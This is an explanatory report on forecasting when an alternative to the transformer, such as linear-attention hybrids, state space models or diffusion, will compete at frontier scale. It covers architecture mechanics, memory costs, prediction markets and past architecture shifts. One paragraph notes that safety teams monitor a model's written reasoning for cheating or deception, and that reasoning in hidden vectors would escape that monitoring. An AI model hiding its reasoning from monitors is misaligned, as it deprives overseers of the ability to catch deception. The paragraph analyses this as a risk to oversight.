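# Forecasting when an alternative to the transformer will compete at frontier scale

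## Transformers and the architectures that could replace them

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its architecture is the fixed plan of its computations, as distinct from its size, training data and training method. Almost every leading language model since 2018 has used the transformer architecture, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Researchers have since proposed many replacements, mostly because a transformer needs a lot of computation to process long texts. Forecasting when an alternative will match the transformer at frontier scale, meaning in training runs close to the largest of the day, requires first understanding what the transformer computes and which part of that computation the alternative would remove.

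### One transformer layer, step by step

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In the 2017 model each vector had 512 numbers; large models now use several thousand. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which then works on each token separately.

Attention begins by multiplying each token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers. This gives three shorter vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. Roughly, the key is a label, the value is the content filed under that label, and the query is a search term. For token number t, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to t (multiply the two vectors entry by entry, then add up), so that each of those tokens gets a score. It divides the scores by the square root of d,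 the length of a key. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, where aₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ / √d)

Packing the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices gives the formula in the 2017 paper, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Its exponential exaggerates differences, so a token whose score is well above the rest gets nearly all the weight, and the layer can copy one detail from a long text almost unchanged. The formula divides by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where training barely adjusts the weights.

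A layer runs several such computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins the results. The original model had eight heads per layer, with keys of length 64.

In full attention, the model compares every token with every earlier token, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 4,000 tokens needs about 8 million comparisons per head and layer, while one of a million tokens needs about 500 billion.

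The feed-forward part multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, sets the negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the 2017 model, this step widened the vector from 512 entries to 2,048 and then narrowed it back to 512. Both parts of the layer add their output to their input instead of replacing it, which makes deep stacks of layers easier to train.

During training, the hardware can process all positions in a text at once because the whole text is available, but generation has to proceed one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Each new token adds a key and a value in every layer, and the model reads the whole cache to produce the next token. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026),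 memory is usually the binding constraint on generation because the cache grows with every token and every concurrent request.

### The recurrent alternative

Before 2017 the leading language models were recurrent. They carried a state of fixed size from token to token and updated it at each step. The best-known type was the LSTM (long short-term memory). Vaswani and colleagues' main objection was that a recurrent layer of this kind needs n sequential steps to process n tokens, whereas attention needs only a constant number. They also estimated that attention takes about n²d operations and recurrence about nd², where d here is the width of the token vectors. Attention therefore takes fewer operations when the number of tokens is smaller than the vector width, as it was for single sentences in 2017. At a million tokens and a width of 7,000, attention takes about 140 times as many operations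 as recurrence.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed how to get a recurrent model out of attention itself. Suppose the exponential and the normalisation are gone, so that each value simply counts in proportion to the dot product qₜ·kᵢ. The output is then the sum of vᵢ(kᵢᵀqₜ) over all earlier tokens. The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum, and what remains inside is a matrix that does not depend on the query at all:

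Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with output oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The product vₜkₜᵀ is a d-by-d table of every entry of the value times every entry of the key. The layer adds this table to S and can then discard the token's key and value. The size of S and the work per token stay the same however long the text gets. This is the basic form of linear attention. The 2020 version also passes queries and keys through a simple function that makes their entries positive, and keeps a running total for normalisation. It cannot reproduce softmax exactly, because the function that would do so has an output with infinitely many dimensions.

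The old objection that each step must wait for the one before it mostly doesn't apply here. The update is a plain sum, so the hardware can compute it for many tokens in parallel during training and step by step during generation. Katharopoulos and colleagues measured generation up to 4,000 times faster than an ordinary transformer's on very long sequences.

Linear attention loses detail when keys overlap. If two keys of length one are perpendicular, multiplying S by the first key returns exactly the first value. If their dot product is 0.3, it returns the first value plus 0.3 times the second, and each further overlapping key adds more noise. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular keys. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* that the rank of S, the number of independent directions it holds, never exceeds the smaller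 of d and t, the number of tokens read so far. In Qwen3-Next, the model they examined, d is 128, so after 128 tokens a linear attention head has to overwrite some earlier information or fail to store some of what follows.

How much a whole model suffers from this is less clear, since it has many heads. Sun and colleagues found that the heads whose state had filled up were often the dispensable ones, and pruning them did little harm to accuracy. Still, plain linear attention does worse in practice: *KVBuffer* (2026) lists weaker retrieval from long texts and lower overall quality among its known faults. (What a fixed-size memory can never do, even in principle, belongs to the later question of whether the transformer is a local or a global optimum.)

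Newer versions use the limited space better. The delta rule, which Chen, Choudhari and colleagues explain in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (2026), first reads out what the memory currently returns for the new key, and then writes only the correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Here βₜ sets the strength of the write. Gated versions also shrink the old contents slightly at each step, so stale entries fade.

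### How much memory each needs

The example model has 32 layers, eight key-value heads per layer, and keys and values of length 128, and it stores each number in two bytes. With full attention, each token adds 2 × 8 × 128 numbers to each layer's cache, which is 4,096 bytes per layer, or about 131 kilobytes over all 32 layers. A linear-attention layer with the same heads keeps eight 128-by-128 matrices, which take up about 262 kilobytes however long the context is. The last column of the table shows a model with eight full-attention layers and 24 linear-attention layers.

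| Length of text | Cache, full attention only | State, linear attention only | Both, in a mix of 8 and 24 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 524 MB | 8.4 MB | 137 MB |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 131 GB | 8.4 MB | 32.8 GB |

Below 64 tokens, the state is larger than the cache. At 4,000 tokens, the cache is about 60 times larger than the state, which is a minor problem at most. At a million tokens, it is more than 15,000 times larger, and the cache for one conversation no longer fits in the 80 GB of memory on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

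Real designs are close to this. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web search, gives the same cache per token for a version with 32 full-attention layers. At 256,000 tokens, that version needs 32 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte), while a version of similar size with seven full-attention and 21 linear layers needs 7 GiB.

The 8.4 MB figure is on the low side, because designers of large models use some of the memory they save for a bigger state. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* page lists a configuration for that 2.8-trillion-parameter model in which the linear layers have 96 heads of width 128, which makes about 430 MB at four bytes per number. Memory also isn't quite constant once a model is in service, because providers reuse computations when a new request begins with the same text as an old one. This is easy with a cache, because any prefix of the text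 has its own stretch of the cache. A recurrent state has to be saved at the right moment, and Chen and colleagues report that vLLM, a widely used serving program, therefore stores a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt.

### The candidates

Sparse attention changes the transformer least. It keeps the softmax formula but applies it to only some of the earlier tokens, either a window of the most recent ones or a new selection for each query. Both methods save computation, but only the window limits the size of the cache. With per-query selection, every earlier token has to stay in memory because a later query may select it.

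A hybrid mixes full-attention layers with recurrent or linear-attention layers. The usual design, described in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025), repeats a block of several linear layers followed by one full-attention layer, so that a few layers keep exact access to the whole text and the others use less compute and memory. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) gives ratios of three to one for Qwen3.5-397B and seven to one for Ring-2.5-1T, both large open models. A three-to-one ratio removes three quarters of the key-value cache, which matches the saving of up to 75% that *Kimi Linear* (2025) reports.

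The label already fits one model, K3.1 Pro, awkwardly. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has 69 linear layers and 24 full-attention layers, but K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November 2026, uses sparse attention in those 24 layers. Each query in those layers reaches at most 2,048 positions, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Strictly speaking, K3.1 Pro has no full attention, though it still has softmax attention and a growing cache.

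Purely recurrent models drop attention over earlier tokens and keep only a fixed-size state. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in 2023, is a state space model, a type of model that comes from control theory. Its rules for keeping and writing information depend on the current token. RWKV, an open-source project, combines transformer-style parallel training with a decaying recurrent memory. xLSTM, a 2024 revision of the LSTM, has a matrix memory that uses the same vkᵀ write as linear attention.

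Looped models and diffusion language models are harder to place on this scale because most of them keep attention and change how the model uses its layers. A looped model sends the vectors through the same block of layers several times, adding computation without adding parameters. The Universal Transformer of 2018, an early example, is recurrent over depth, from one pass through the layers to the next, and can still store the text in an ordinary key-value cache.

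A diffusion language model starts with blank or scrambled tokens and refines many of them at once over several passes, rather than generating text from left to right. This can be fast when there are fewer passes than tokens. The network is usually a transformer whose tokens can also attend to later positions, so whether a success for diffusion would count as replacing the transformer depends on whether "architecture" includes the order of generation.

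Mixture-of-experts is missing from this list although most large models now use it. It replaces a layer's single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, the model uses 16 of 896 experts per token, and so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters. By a reasonable convention, people usually count such models as transformers because the change stays inside the feed-forward part, and tokens still exchange information through attention, with the same cache and the same growth in computation. *LLMs are complicated now* (Barber, 2026) describes how far the leading open models have moved from a clean stack of identical layers, with several kinds of attention and with routing spreading from the feed-forward part to other parts of the network.

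### Loss, compute and scaling laws

Comparisons between these designs mostly rest on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. No model can reach a loss of zero, because that would require predicting every token with certainty, and text is not fully predictable.

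Training compute is the number of additions and multiplications used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per training token. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for each token count. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The larger transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. It translated English into German better than the strongest earlier system in the paper's comparison, a combination of several convolutional networks that took more than three times as much compute.

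A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of smaller training runs, that predicts the loss from compute, parameters or data. A typical form is L = E + A·C^(−α), where C is compute, E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α come from the fit. The exponent α tends to be small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute reduces the loss above E by only 11%, and halving it would take about a million times the compute.

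This makes small differences between architectures valuable. On the same curve, a challenger that cuts the loss above E by 2% matches a transformer trained with 1.5 times as much compute, a factor known as the compute-equivalent gain. A difference that small is also easy to mismeasure, because tuning the baseline slightly better can remove it.

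## Wording the question so that it can be settled

Kimi K3 could be used to argue either that an alternative to the transformer already competes at frontier scale or that none does. About three quarters of its attention layers are linear, but the rest still use full attention. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about the model and still give probabilities of 95% and 5%, because "alternative", "competitive" and "frontier scale" are all loose terms.

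### What counts as an alternative

The strictest option is to require a model with no full attention. Anyone who has the weights can check this, but K3.1 Pro would qualify, and most people would want to exclude it because its sparse attention still needs a cache that grows with the text. The question could instead forbid such a cache in any layer. This would allow layers that see only a window of recent tokens but exclude those that select from everything the model has read.

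A rule that full attention must be a minority of the model lets hybrids in, but it has to specify whether to count layers or arithmetic. In a hybrid with three linear layers for every full-attention layer, full attention makes up 25% of the layers but does more than 99% of the multiplications that move information between tokens at the end of a million-token text. At that point, a full-attention head with keys and values of length 128 does about 256 million multiplications per token, whereas a head that uses the delta rule does about 49,000. Layers are still the better unit, since they are easy to count and their number doesn't change with the length of the text.

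The loosest option counts any substantial fusion of a transformer with something else as an alternative, so somebody has to judge what is substantial, and the forecast can depend heavily on that judgement. Manifold's *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?* is a play-money prediction market on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) will need. On May 9, 2026, its traders gave 50% to breakthroughs that build on transformers and 5% to large non-transformer models such as Mamba. Most of the rest went to a wider change of paradigm. The market had only nine traders, so these numbers mean little, but a question that counts hybrids as alternatives is much more likely to resolve yes than one that does not.

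### What counts as competitive

Equal loss for equal compute is the cleanest reading of "compete" because it isolates the architecture. The losses are comparable only if both models train on the same data and use the same tokenizer. At frontier scale that means paying for two enormous runs, which a laboratory has little reason to do once it has chosen an architecture. Developers usually publish less controlled comparisons. Moonshot AI credits Kimi K3 with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but this figure combines the effects of new attention layers, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes.

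Benchmark scores are public for nearly every leading model, but they reflect the training data and everything a developer does after the main training run as well as the architecture, so a good score doesn't show that the architecture caused it. A question that asks when an alternative will "equal" the transformer also needs to list the tests, because a model can lead on one task without leading overall. According to the State of AI Report, Kimi K3 reached first place in July 2026 on the WebDev board of Arena, a site where users compare models, but it did not lead overall.

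Adoption by a leading laboratory is harder to fake because the laboratory risks its own money. But a laboratory may stay with the transformer out of caution, so adoption is a poor measure of merit. It is also hard to observe, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the layer designs of their leading models.

An architecture can also compete without winning. If a challenger matched the transformer on every test at half the cost, a question about which architecture holds the top scores would still resolve in the transformer's favor.

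### What counts as frontier scale

A definition of "frontier scale" based on a fixed amount of compute goes out of date quickly. The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

A threshold set relative to the largest known training run rises as frontier compute grows. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimated that frontier training compute was growing roughly fivefold a year. One tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at that growth rate a run of this size is about 17 months behind the largest. A model that uses 104 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K3 does, would reach that amount after about 80 trillion training tokens, at six FLOP per parameter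 per token.

A threshold stricter than a tenth could exclude the models that a challenger has to match, because the best model is often not the largest run. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Grok 4 was trained on more text than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the newsletter Transformer.

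The weak point is the word "known". If compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest run by December 2026 is nearer 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a tenth of that is about the compute used to train Grok 4. Many of the published figures are also rough. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers some of them from benchmark scores. If the challenger uses compute more efficiently than a transformer, an estimate based on transformer scores will overstate how much compute it used.

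### The Rush–Frankle wager

The best-known attempt to settle the question is a bet between two computer scientists. Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist at the model-training company MosaicML, bet that on January 1, 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks. Sasha Rush, then at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet against it because he was interested in S4, a state space model that preceded Mamba.

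Rush expected to lose the bet almost from the start. In October 2022, Rush told Stanford's CS224U podcast that laboratories have to plan very large training runs years ahead and will not risk many major changes, even if a better architecture exists. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing, and that it differed slightly from the question of which model is best at a hundred million parameters. In the Gradient Dissent podcast episode *Jonathan Frankle*, Frankle argued that there is little reason to replace attention because it works well and takes little compute compared with the feed-forward layers of a very large model. The compute comparison holds for short texts but not for very long ones. Frankle also thought that insights like attention are rare. Frankle still felt "very good" about the bet in November 2024, according to TubeGraph's summary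 of another podcast.

Neither bettor seems to have defined "Transformer-like" precisely. On Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that mirrors the wager, one trader reported asking Rush about mixture-of-experts models and being told that they count as transformers as long as the experts do. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers, but got only a fellow trader's opinion, so the bettors would still have to decide whether a hybrid counts if one ever led the field. On the podcast, Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model built from transformer blocks would count and said the two would have to discuss it.

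### One hybrid under eight rules

If the best model in the world had three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer, Frankle would probably win the wager, because such a model is like a transformer in most respects.

The forecasting site Metaculus has two relevant questions. Matthew Barnett, who also wrote one of the Manifold markets below, posted question 4892, *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), with a deadline in December 2025. "Derived" is a broad term, so the hybrid clearly qualifies. Question 16179, written by the users will_aldred and elifland, opened in May 2024 and has the same date as the wager. It asks whether transformer models will still lead on most language benchmarks. It omits the "-like", so a literal reading leaves a little more room for doubt.

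Leo Gao's Manifold market, *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, is about a major paradigm shift. It resolves Yes if the best model is "still recognizable as a transformer with modifications", and No if the model differs from transformers at least as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. Close calls resolve Yes. The hybrid easily counts as a transformer. A model made only of linear attention would be a harder case, because it is a recurrent network and so differs from a transformer by as much as a No requires.

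Barnett's own market, Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, has the most detailed definition of a transformer-like model. The definition allows close approximations of self-attention, including kernelized attention, which is the 2020 form of linear attention. It also allows added recurrent layers, so the hybrid qualifies on both counts. Barnett also allows methods that decode many tokens in parallel, so a diffusion model with a transformer inside would count too.

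Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, by the user Robincvgr, classifies a model by how its tokens exchange information. A model is a transformer if attention does more than half of the mixing, measured by parameters in the relevant layers. Linear attention counts as attention, so the hybrid scores 100%. Mamba and RWKV do not count, so replacing the hybrid's linear-attention layers with Mamba layers would lower its score to about 25%, and it would no longer be a transformer. But the second version of Mamba updates its memory in the same way as gated linear attention, so the classification would depend on which research tradition named the layer. If the public information is unclear, Robincvgr's rule is to use the developer's marketing of the model.

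In Thib's Manifold market, *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, a hybrid that contains transformer components explicitly does not count as a loss of dominance. In Jasonb's Manifold market, *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" does count as new, as does a model that generates text mainly by diffusion, but mixture-of-experts does not. Jasonb also requires the model to match ordinary transformers at most tasks and be clearly better in some important respect, such as needing far less data, so a hybrid could meet the architectural requirement and still fail the others.

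| Question | Is the hybrid a transformer? | What the price measures | Earlier price | Latest recorded price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wager, Manifold | Probably | Transformer stays on top | 56%, August 17, 2025 | 64%, April 19, 2026 |
| 16179, Metaculus | Probably | Transformer stays on top | 72%, October 20, 2024 | 98%, late October 2025 |
| 4892, Metaculus | Yes | Transformer stays on top | 85%, October 20, 2024 | 94%, November 3, 2025 |
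| Gao, Manifold | Yes | Transformer stays on top | 68%, December 15, 2024 | 97%, December 14, 2025 |
| Barnett, Manifold | Yes | Best model is transformer-like | 63%, September 14, 2025 | 63%, October 29, 2025 |
| Robincvgr, Manifold | Yes | First AGI is a transformer | 51%, February 1, 2026 | 44%, February 23, 2026 |
| Thib, Manifold | Yes | Transformer loses dominance | 16%, February 1, 2026 | 15%, April 19, 2026 |
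| Jasonb, Manifold | No, it is new | New architecture succeeds | 39%, September 14, 2025 | 27%, April 19, 2026 |

Question 4892 and Gao's market have expired, and by either rule the answer at the deadline should have been yes. In autumn 2025, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues surveyed the challengers and found no non-transformer in the top ten of any major benchmark, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*. The other six questions are still open, and all of the prices were recorded before Kimi K3 was released.

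### How much the prices are worth

Forecasters on Metaculus and Manifold have given very different probabilities to nearly the same proposition. Around August 2025, question 16179 stood at 92% on Metaculus, while the wager stood at 56% on Manifold. By April 2026, the Manifold probability had risen only to 64%.

The difference in wording explains little of the gap between the two prices. Manifold's "transformer-like" covers at least as much as "transformer models", so its price should have been higher. Some traders may have been allowing for the risk that Rush and Frankle would rule against a hybrid, but that ruling would have mattered only if a hybrid led most benchmarks.

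Thin trading and weak incentives look like better explanations. The wager market gained only three traders between August 2025 and April 2026, from 126 to 129. Anyone sure of the outcome could have bought at 64% and made a 56% profit by January, but only in play money that would have been tied up for more than eight months. Metaculus forecasters don't have to tie up any money, so they can move to 98% as soon as they believe it. They also risk nothing by copying the crowd, and there are only 19 of them.

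Gao's market has a similar history. In December 2024, with a year to go, Manifold had it at 68%. A month later, Metaculus had question 4892 at 87%, even though Gao's rule is at least as favorable to transformers. Metaculus was closer to the outcome. One resolved year is limited evidence, but it is a reason to trust Manifold's long-dated prices less when they are near the middle of the range.

The smaller markets provide almost no information. Barnett's had the same price and total volume on September 14 and October 29, 2025, so apparently nobody traded in it for six weeks. By April 2026, traders had put 155 units of play money into Thib's market, less than the 1,000 that Manifold offers each new user. In Jasonb's market, two purchases of 20 units each are marked with a robot symbol, and the attached comments give a chance of about 35%, based on hybrids that match transformers at smaller scale.

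The forecast on question 16179 rose from 72% to 98%, partly because less time remained for an upset. If the yearly risk had stayed the same, the passing of that year would have raised the forecast to about 84%. The rest of the rise must come from forecasters changing their minds or from new ones joining, as the total grew from 13 to 19. One Manifold trader sold a bet against the transformer because research was moving away from the search for new architectures and towards better reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Others may have shared this reason.

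### Who needs to know, and what they need to know

None of these rules is the correct one, because people who plan around the transformer depend on different parts of it.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its internal numbers. One of their basic tools is the map of attention weights, which shows how much each token drew on each earlier one. Softmax layers compute these weights as they run, but linear layers don't. Researchers can reconstruct an equivalent for linear layers, though with the delta rule each weight also depends on every key written in between. Even a hybrid therefore weakens this tool in most layers. Methods that read the vectors passed from layer to layer should transfer much better, because a hybrid has the same stack of layers as a transformer and the same additions between them.

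Safety teams also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, looking for signs of cheating or deception. A transformer can do only as many steps in a row as it has layers before it must choose a token, so long chains of reasoning have to pass through the text, where a monitor can read them. A model that fed vectors back into itself instead of written tokens, or revised a whole passage at once, would threaten this monitoring more than one that replaced attention layers with linear ones. Such a model could keep all its full-attention layers, so most of the questions in the table are about the wrong event for someone deciding how far to rely on monitoring.

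Chip designers have to commit years ahead, and they would notice a hybrid first because serving it takes less memory per conversation. But Moonshot had to write new low-level code to train Kimi K3's linear layers fast enough, as codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, and to adjust those layers to suit existing chips. The calculation divides by a decay factor that can get very close to zero, and the result used to overflow the number format. According to research notes on Kimi K3 published on Hugging Face, Moonshot limited the decay so that the divisor's reciprocal stays below e⁸⁰ over a block of 16 tokens. That fits the 16-bit format, so the chip's fast matrix units can now do the whole calculation. Moonshot was adapting an alternative to the transformer to hardware that the transformer had shaped. In 2022, Rush worried about a loop of this kind, in which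 chips built for transformers make everything else harder to explore.

For compute planning, the size of an efficiency gain matters far more than the type of layer. With frontier compute growing fivefold a year, a method that is 2.5 times as efficient is equivalent to about seven months of growth, whether the gain comes from linear attention or from cleaner data. The size of the gain also matters to regulators, because if a law applies above a fixed amount of training compute, a more efficient architecture lets more capable models stay below the threshold.

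### Three versions of the question

The three versions below share these conditions. By December 31, 2030, a developer must have released a model trained with at least one tenth of the compute of the largest run known at its release, by Epoch AI's estimates. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the model must score at least as high as the best model had six months before its release. The developer's documents or the released weights must confirm the architecture. This last condition makes a yes less likely than the event itself, because a developer could switch architectures without disclosing it.

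- Version A (hybrid): at least half of the layers that move information between tokens use something other than softmax attention, such as linear attention or a state space layer.
- Version B (no full attention): the model meets version A, and no layer keeps keys and values for the whole text. Windows of recent tokens are allowed. Sparse attention that selects from the whole text is not.
- Version C (not a token-by-token sequence model): the model produces most of its output, including any reasoning before the answer, in some other way than by choosing one token after another. Diffusion over blocks of text counts, and so does reasoning in vectors that the model never writes out.

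Version A follows Jasonb's position on hybrids and applies regardless of whether a layer's inventors called it attention. Every model that meets B also meets A, so B can't be more probable than A. C is separate from both, because a diffusion model may consist entirely of full-attention layers. C excludes the common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them, since the large model still determines the text one token at a time. A looped transformer meets none of the three, even though it does more computation per token without writing it out, so anyone worried about monitoring would need to track it separately.

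## Past architecture changes and the challengers that failed

All three versions of the question are about whether one architecture will replace another within about four years, so a forecaster should know how often that has happened. The reference class, the set of past cases that supplies a base rate, has to include the challengers that failed as well as the ones that won. The winners are easier to date. Since 2012, convolutional networks have replaced hand-built features in computer vision, and transformers have replaced LSTMs in language and U-Nets in image generation. Transformers have also replaced convolutional networks in much of vision, though researchers dispute why.

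Four dates describe each change: first publication, first clear win on a main benchmark, first use in a leading system, and general adoption. The last two involve some judgement, since a field doesn't switch on a particular day. The adoption lag is the time from first publication to first use in a leading system.

### Four changes and their dates

Until 2012 most vision systems relied on features that people designed by hand. An engineer wrote rules for summarising a patch of an image, such as counting the edges at each angle, and a simple classifier learned to sort the summaries. A convolutional network, or ConvNet, learns the rules itself by sliding small filters across the image and adjusting the numbers in them during training. ConvNets date from the 1980s, but their potential became clear in late 2012, according to *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022). That autumn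 a ConvNet called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right class 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Google put a similar network into its photo search in 2013, and by 2014 nearly every team in the competition used a ConvNet.

The lag for ConvNets is 24 years if counted from the first papers and under a year if counted from AlexNet. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) points out that companies were already using ConvNets commercially in the late 1990s, so adoption arguably came before the benchmark win. In between, ConvNets were held back mostly by a lack of data and fast chips.

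The transformer became the standard architecture for language models in about two years. Vaswani and colleagues published it in June 2017, in a paper that reported a record result in translation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that it improved compute efficiency about sevenfold. OpenAI's first GPT followed in June 2018 and Google's BERT in October 2018. By the end of 2019, the models that other researchers built on, such as GPT-2, XLNet and T5, were all transformers.

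*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. Three months later, in January 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, and its best version used a ViT. In January 2022, Liu and colleagues wrote that transformers had begun to overtake ConvNets as the usual choice in vision.

Diffusion image generators start from random noise and remove it over many steps, using a network to estimate the noise at each step. Until 2022 that network was normally a U-Net, a ConvNet that shrinks the image and then enlarges it, with links between layers of matching size. In December 2022 William Peebles and Saining Xie replaced the U-Net with a transformer that reads the image as a sequence of patches, and their model beat every earlier diffusion model on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Stability AI's SDXL still used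 a U-Net in July 2023. The first leading systems with a diffusion transformer were OpenAI's video generator Sora, which Peebles helped to lead, and Stable Diffusion 3, both announced in February 2024.

| Change | First publication | First clear win | First leading system | General adoption | Adoption lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built features to ConvNets | 1989 | October 2012 | Google photo search, 2013 | About 2014 | 24 years |
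| LSTMs to transformers | June 2017 | June 2017 | GPT, June 2018 | 2019 | 12 months |
| ConvNets to vision transformers | October 2020 | October 2020 | CLIP, January 2021 | About 2022 | 3 months |
| U-Nets to diffusion transformers | December 2022 | December 2022 | Sora and Stable Diffusion 3, February 2024 | Late 2024 | 14 months |

The short lags depend on which paper counts as first. Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe an earlier model by Cordonnier and colleagues as very similar to theirs. That model applied full attention to patches of two by two pixels, which limited it to small images. Measuring from that paper would lengthen the lag in vision from three months to about a year.

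In the three transformer cases, the paper that introduced the architecture also reported the winning result. This was possible because a single research team could then train a record-breaking model. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4 is more than 20 million times what the larger transformer of 2017 used. A challenger's first paper today will normally report only small-scale results, so the gap between publication and first win is likely to be longer than in these cases.

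All three also went through a hybrid stage. Translation systems combined recurrent networks with attention from 2014. Liu and colleagues note that before ViT, researchers mostly tried adding attention to ConvNets, and the U-Nets in diffusion models had contained some attention layers since 2020. Each time, the version without the old layers arrived roughly three years after the hybrid. This history is weak evidence that today's mixtures of full and linear attention are the same halfway stage, which would favor version B. In each past case attention took over, and it moves information more exactly than the layers it replaced but uses more compute. Linear attention would have to take over by using less compute while retaining less information. The pattern may also look stronger than it is because hybrids that led nowhere are easy to forget.

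### How much of the vision transformer's win was architecture

ViT changes very little about the language transformer. It cuts a picture into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, multiplies the pixel values of each square by a learned matrix, and treats the result as a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens. Every layer of a ConvNet is built on the assumptions that neighboring pixels are related and that an object looks the same wherever it appears. ViT has to learn most of this from examples.

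That made the result depend on the amount of data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, with 1.3 million images, ViT scored a few percentage points below ConvNets of similar size. After pretraining on JFT-300M, Google's private collection of about 300 million labelled images, the largest ViT reached 88.55% on ImageNet, compared with 88.5% for the best ConvNet. The difference in accuracy was negligible, but pretraining took 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU chips for ViT and 12,300 for the ConvNet.

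A comparison on the same data looks even better for the transformer. A smaller ViT scored 87.76% after 680 core-days of training, while a large ResNet, the standard ConvNet design of the time, scored 87.54% after 9,900. Dosovitskiy and colleagues warned that the training schedule, optimizer and other settings also affect how much compute a model needs, so the 15-fold difference does not measure how much attention contributes.

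Liu and colleagues tried to separate these influences. They started with ResNet-50, from 2015, and changed one thing at a time, without adding attention, until it resembled Swin-T, a transformer of similar size and compute that attends within local windows. The original ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on ImageNet and Swin-T scored 81.3%.

| Change to ResNet-50, in order | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Modern training: 300 passes over the data instead of 90, a newer optimizer, more varied distortions of the pictures | 78.8% |
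| Different division of layers between stages, and input cut into patches | 79.5% |
| Filters that each handle one channel, in a wider network | 80.5% |
| Blocks that widen in the middle, and filters of 7 by 7 instead of 3 by 3 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions | 81.3% |
| Fewer and different normalisation layers, separate shrinking layers | 82.0% |

The training recipe alone closed 2.7 points of the original 5.2-point gap, and design choices copied from transformers more than closed the rest. The split would probably differ if the changes were made in another order, but attention itself seems to explain little or none of the gap in this experiment. Liu and colleagues called the finished network ConvNeXt. Pretrained on 14 million images, its large version scored 87.5%, against 87.3% for the matching Swin model.

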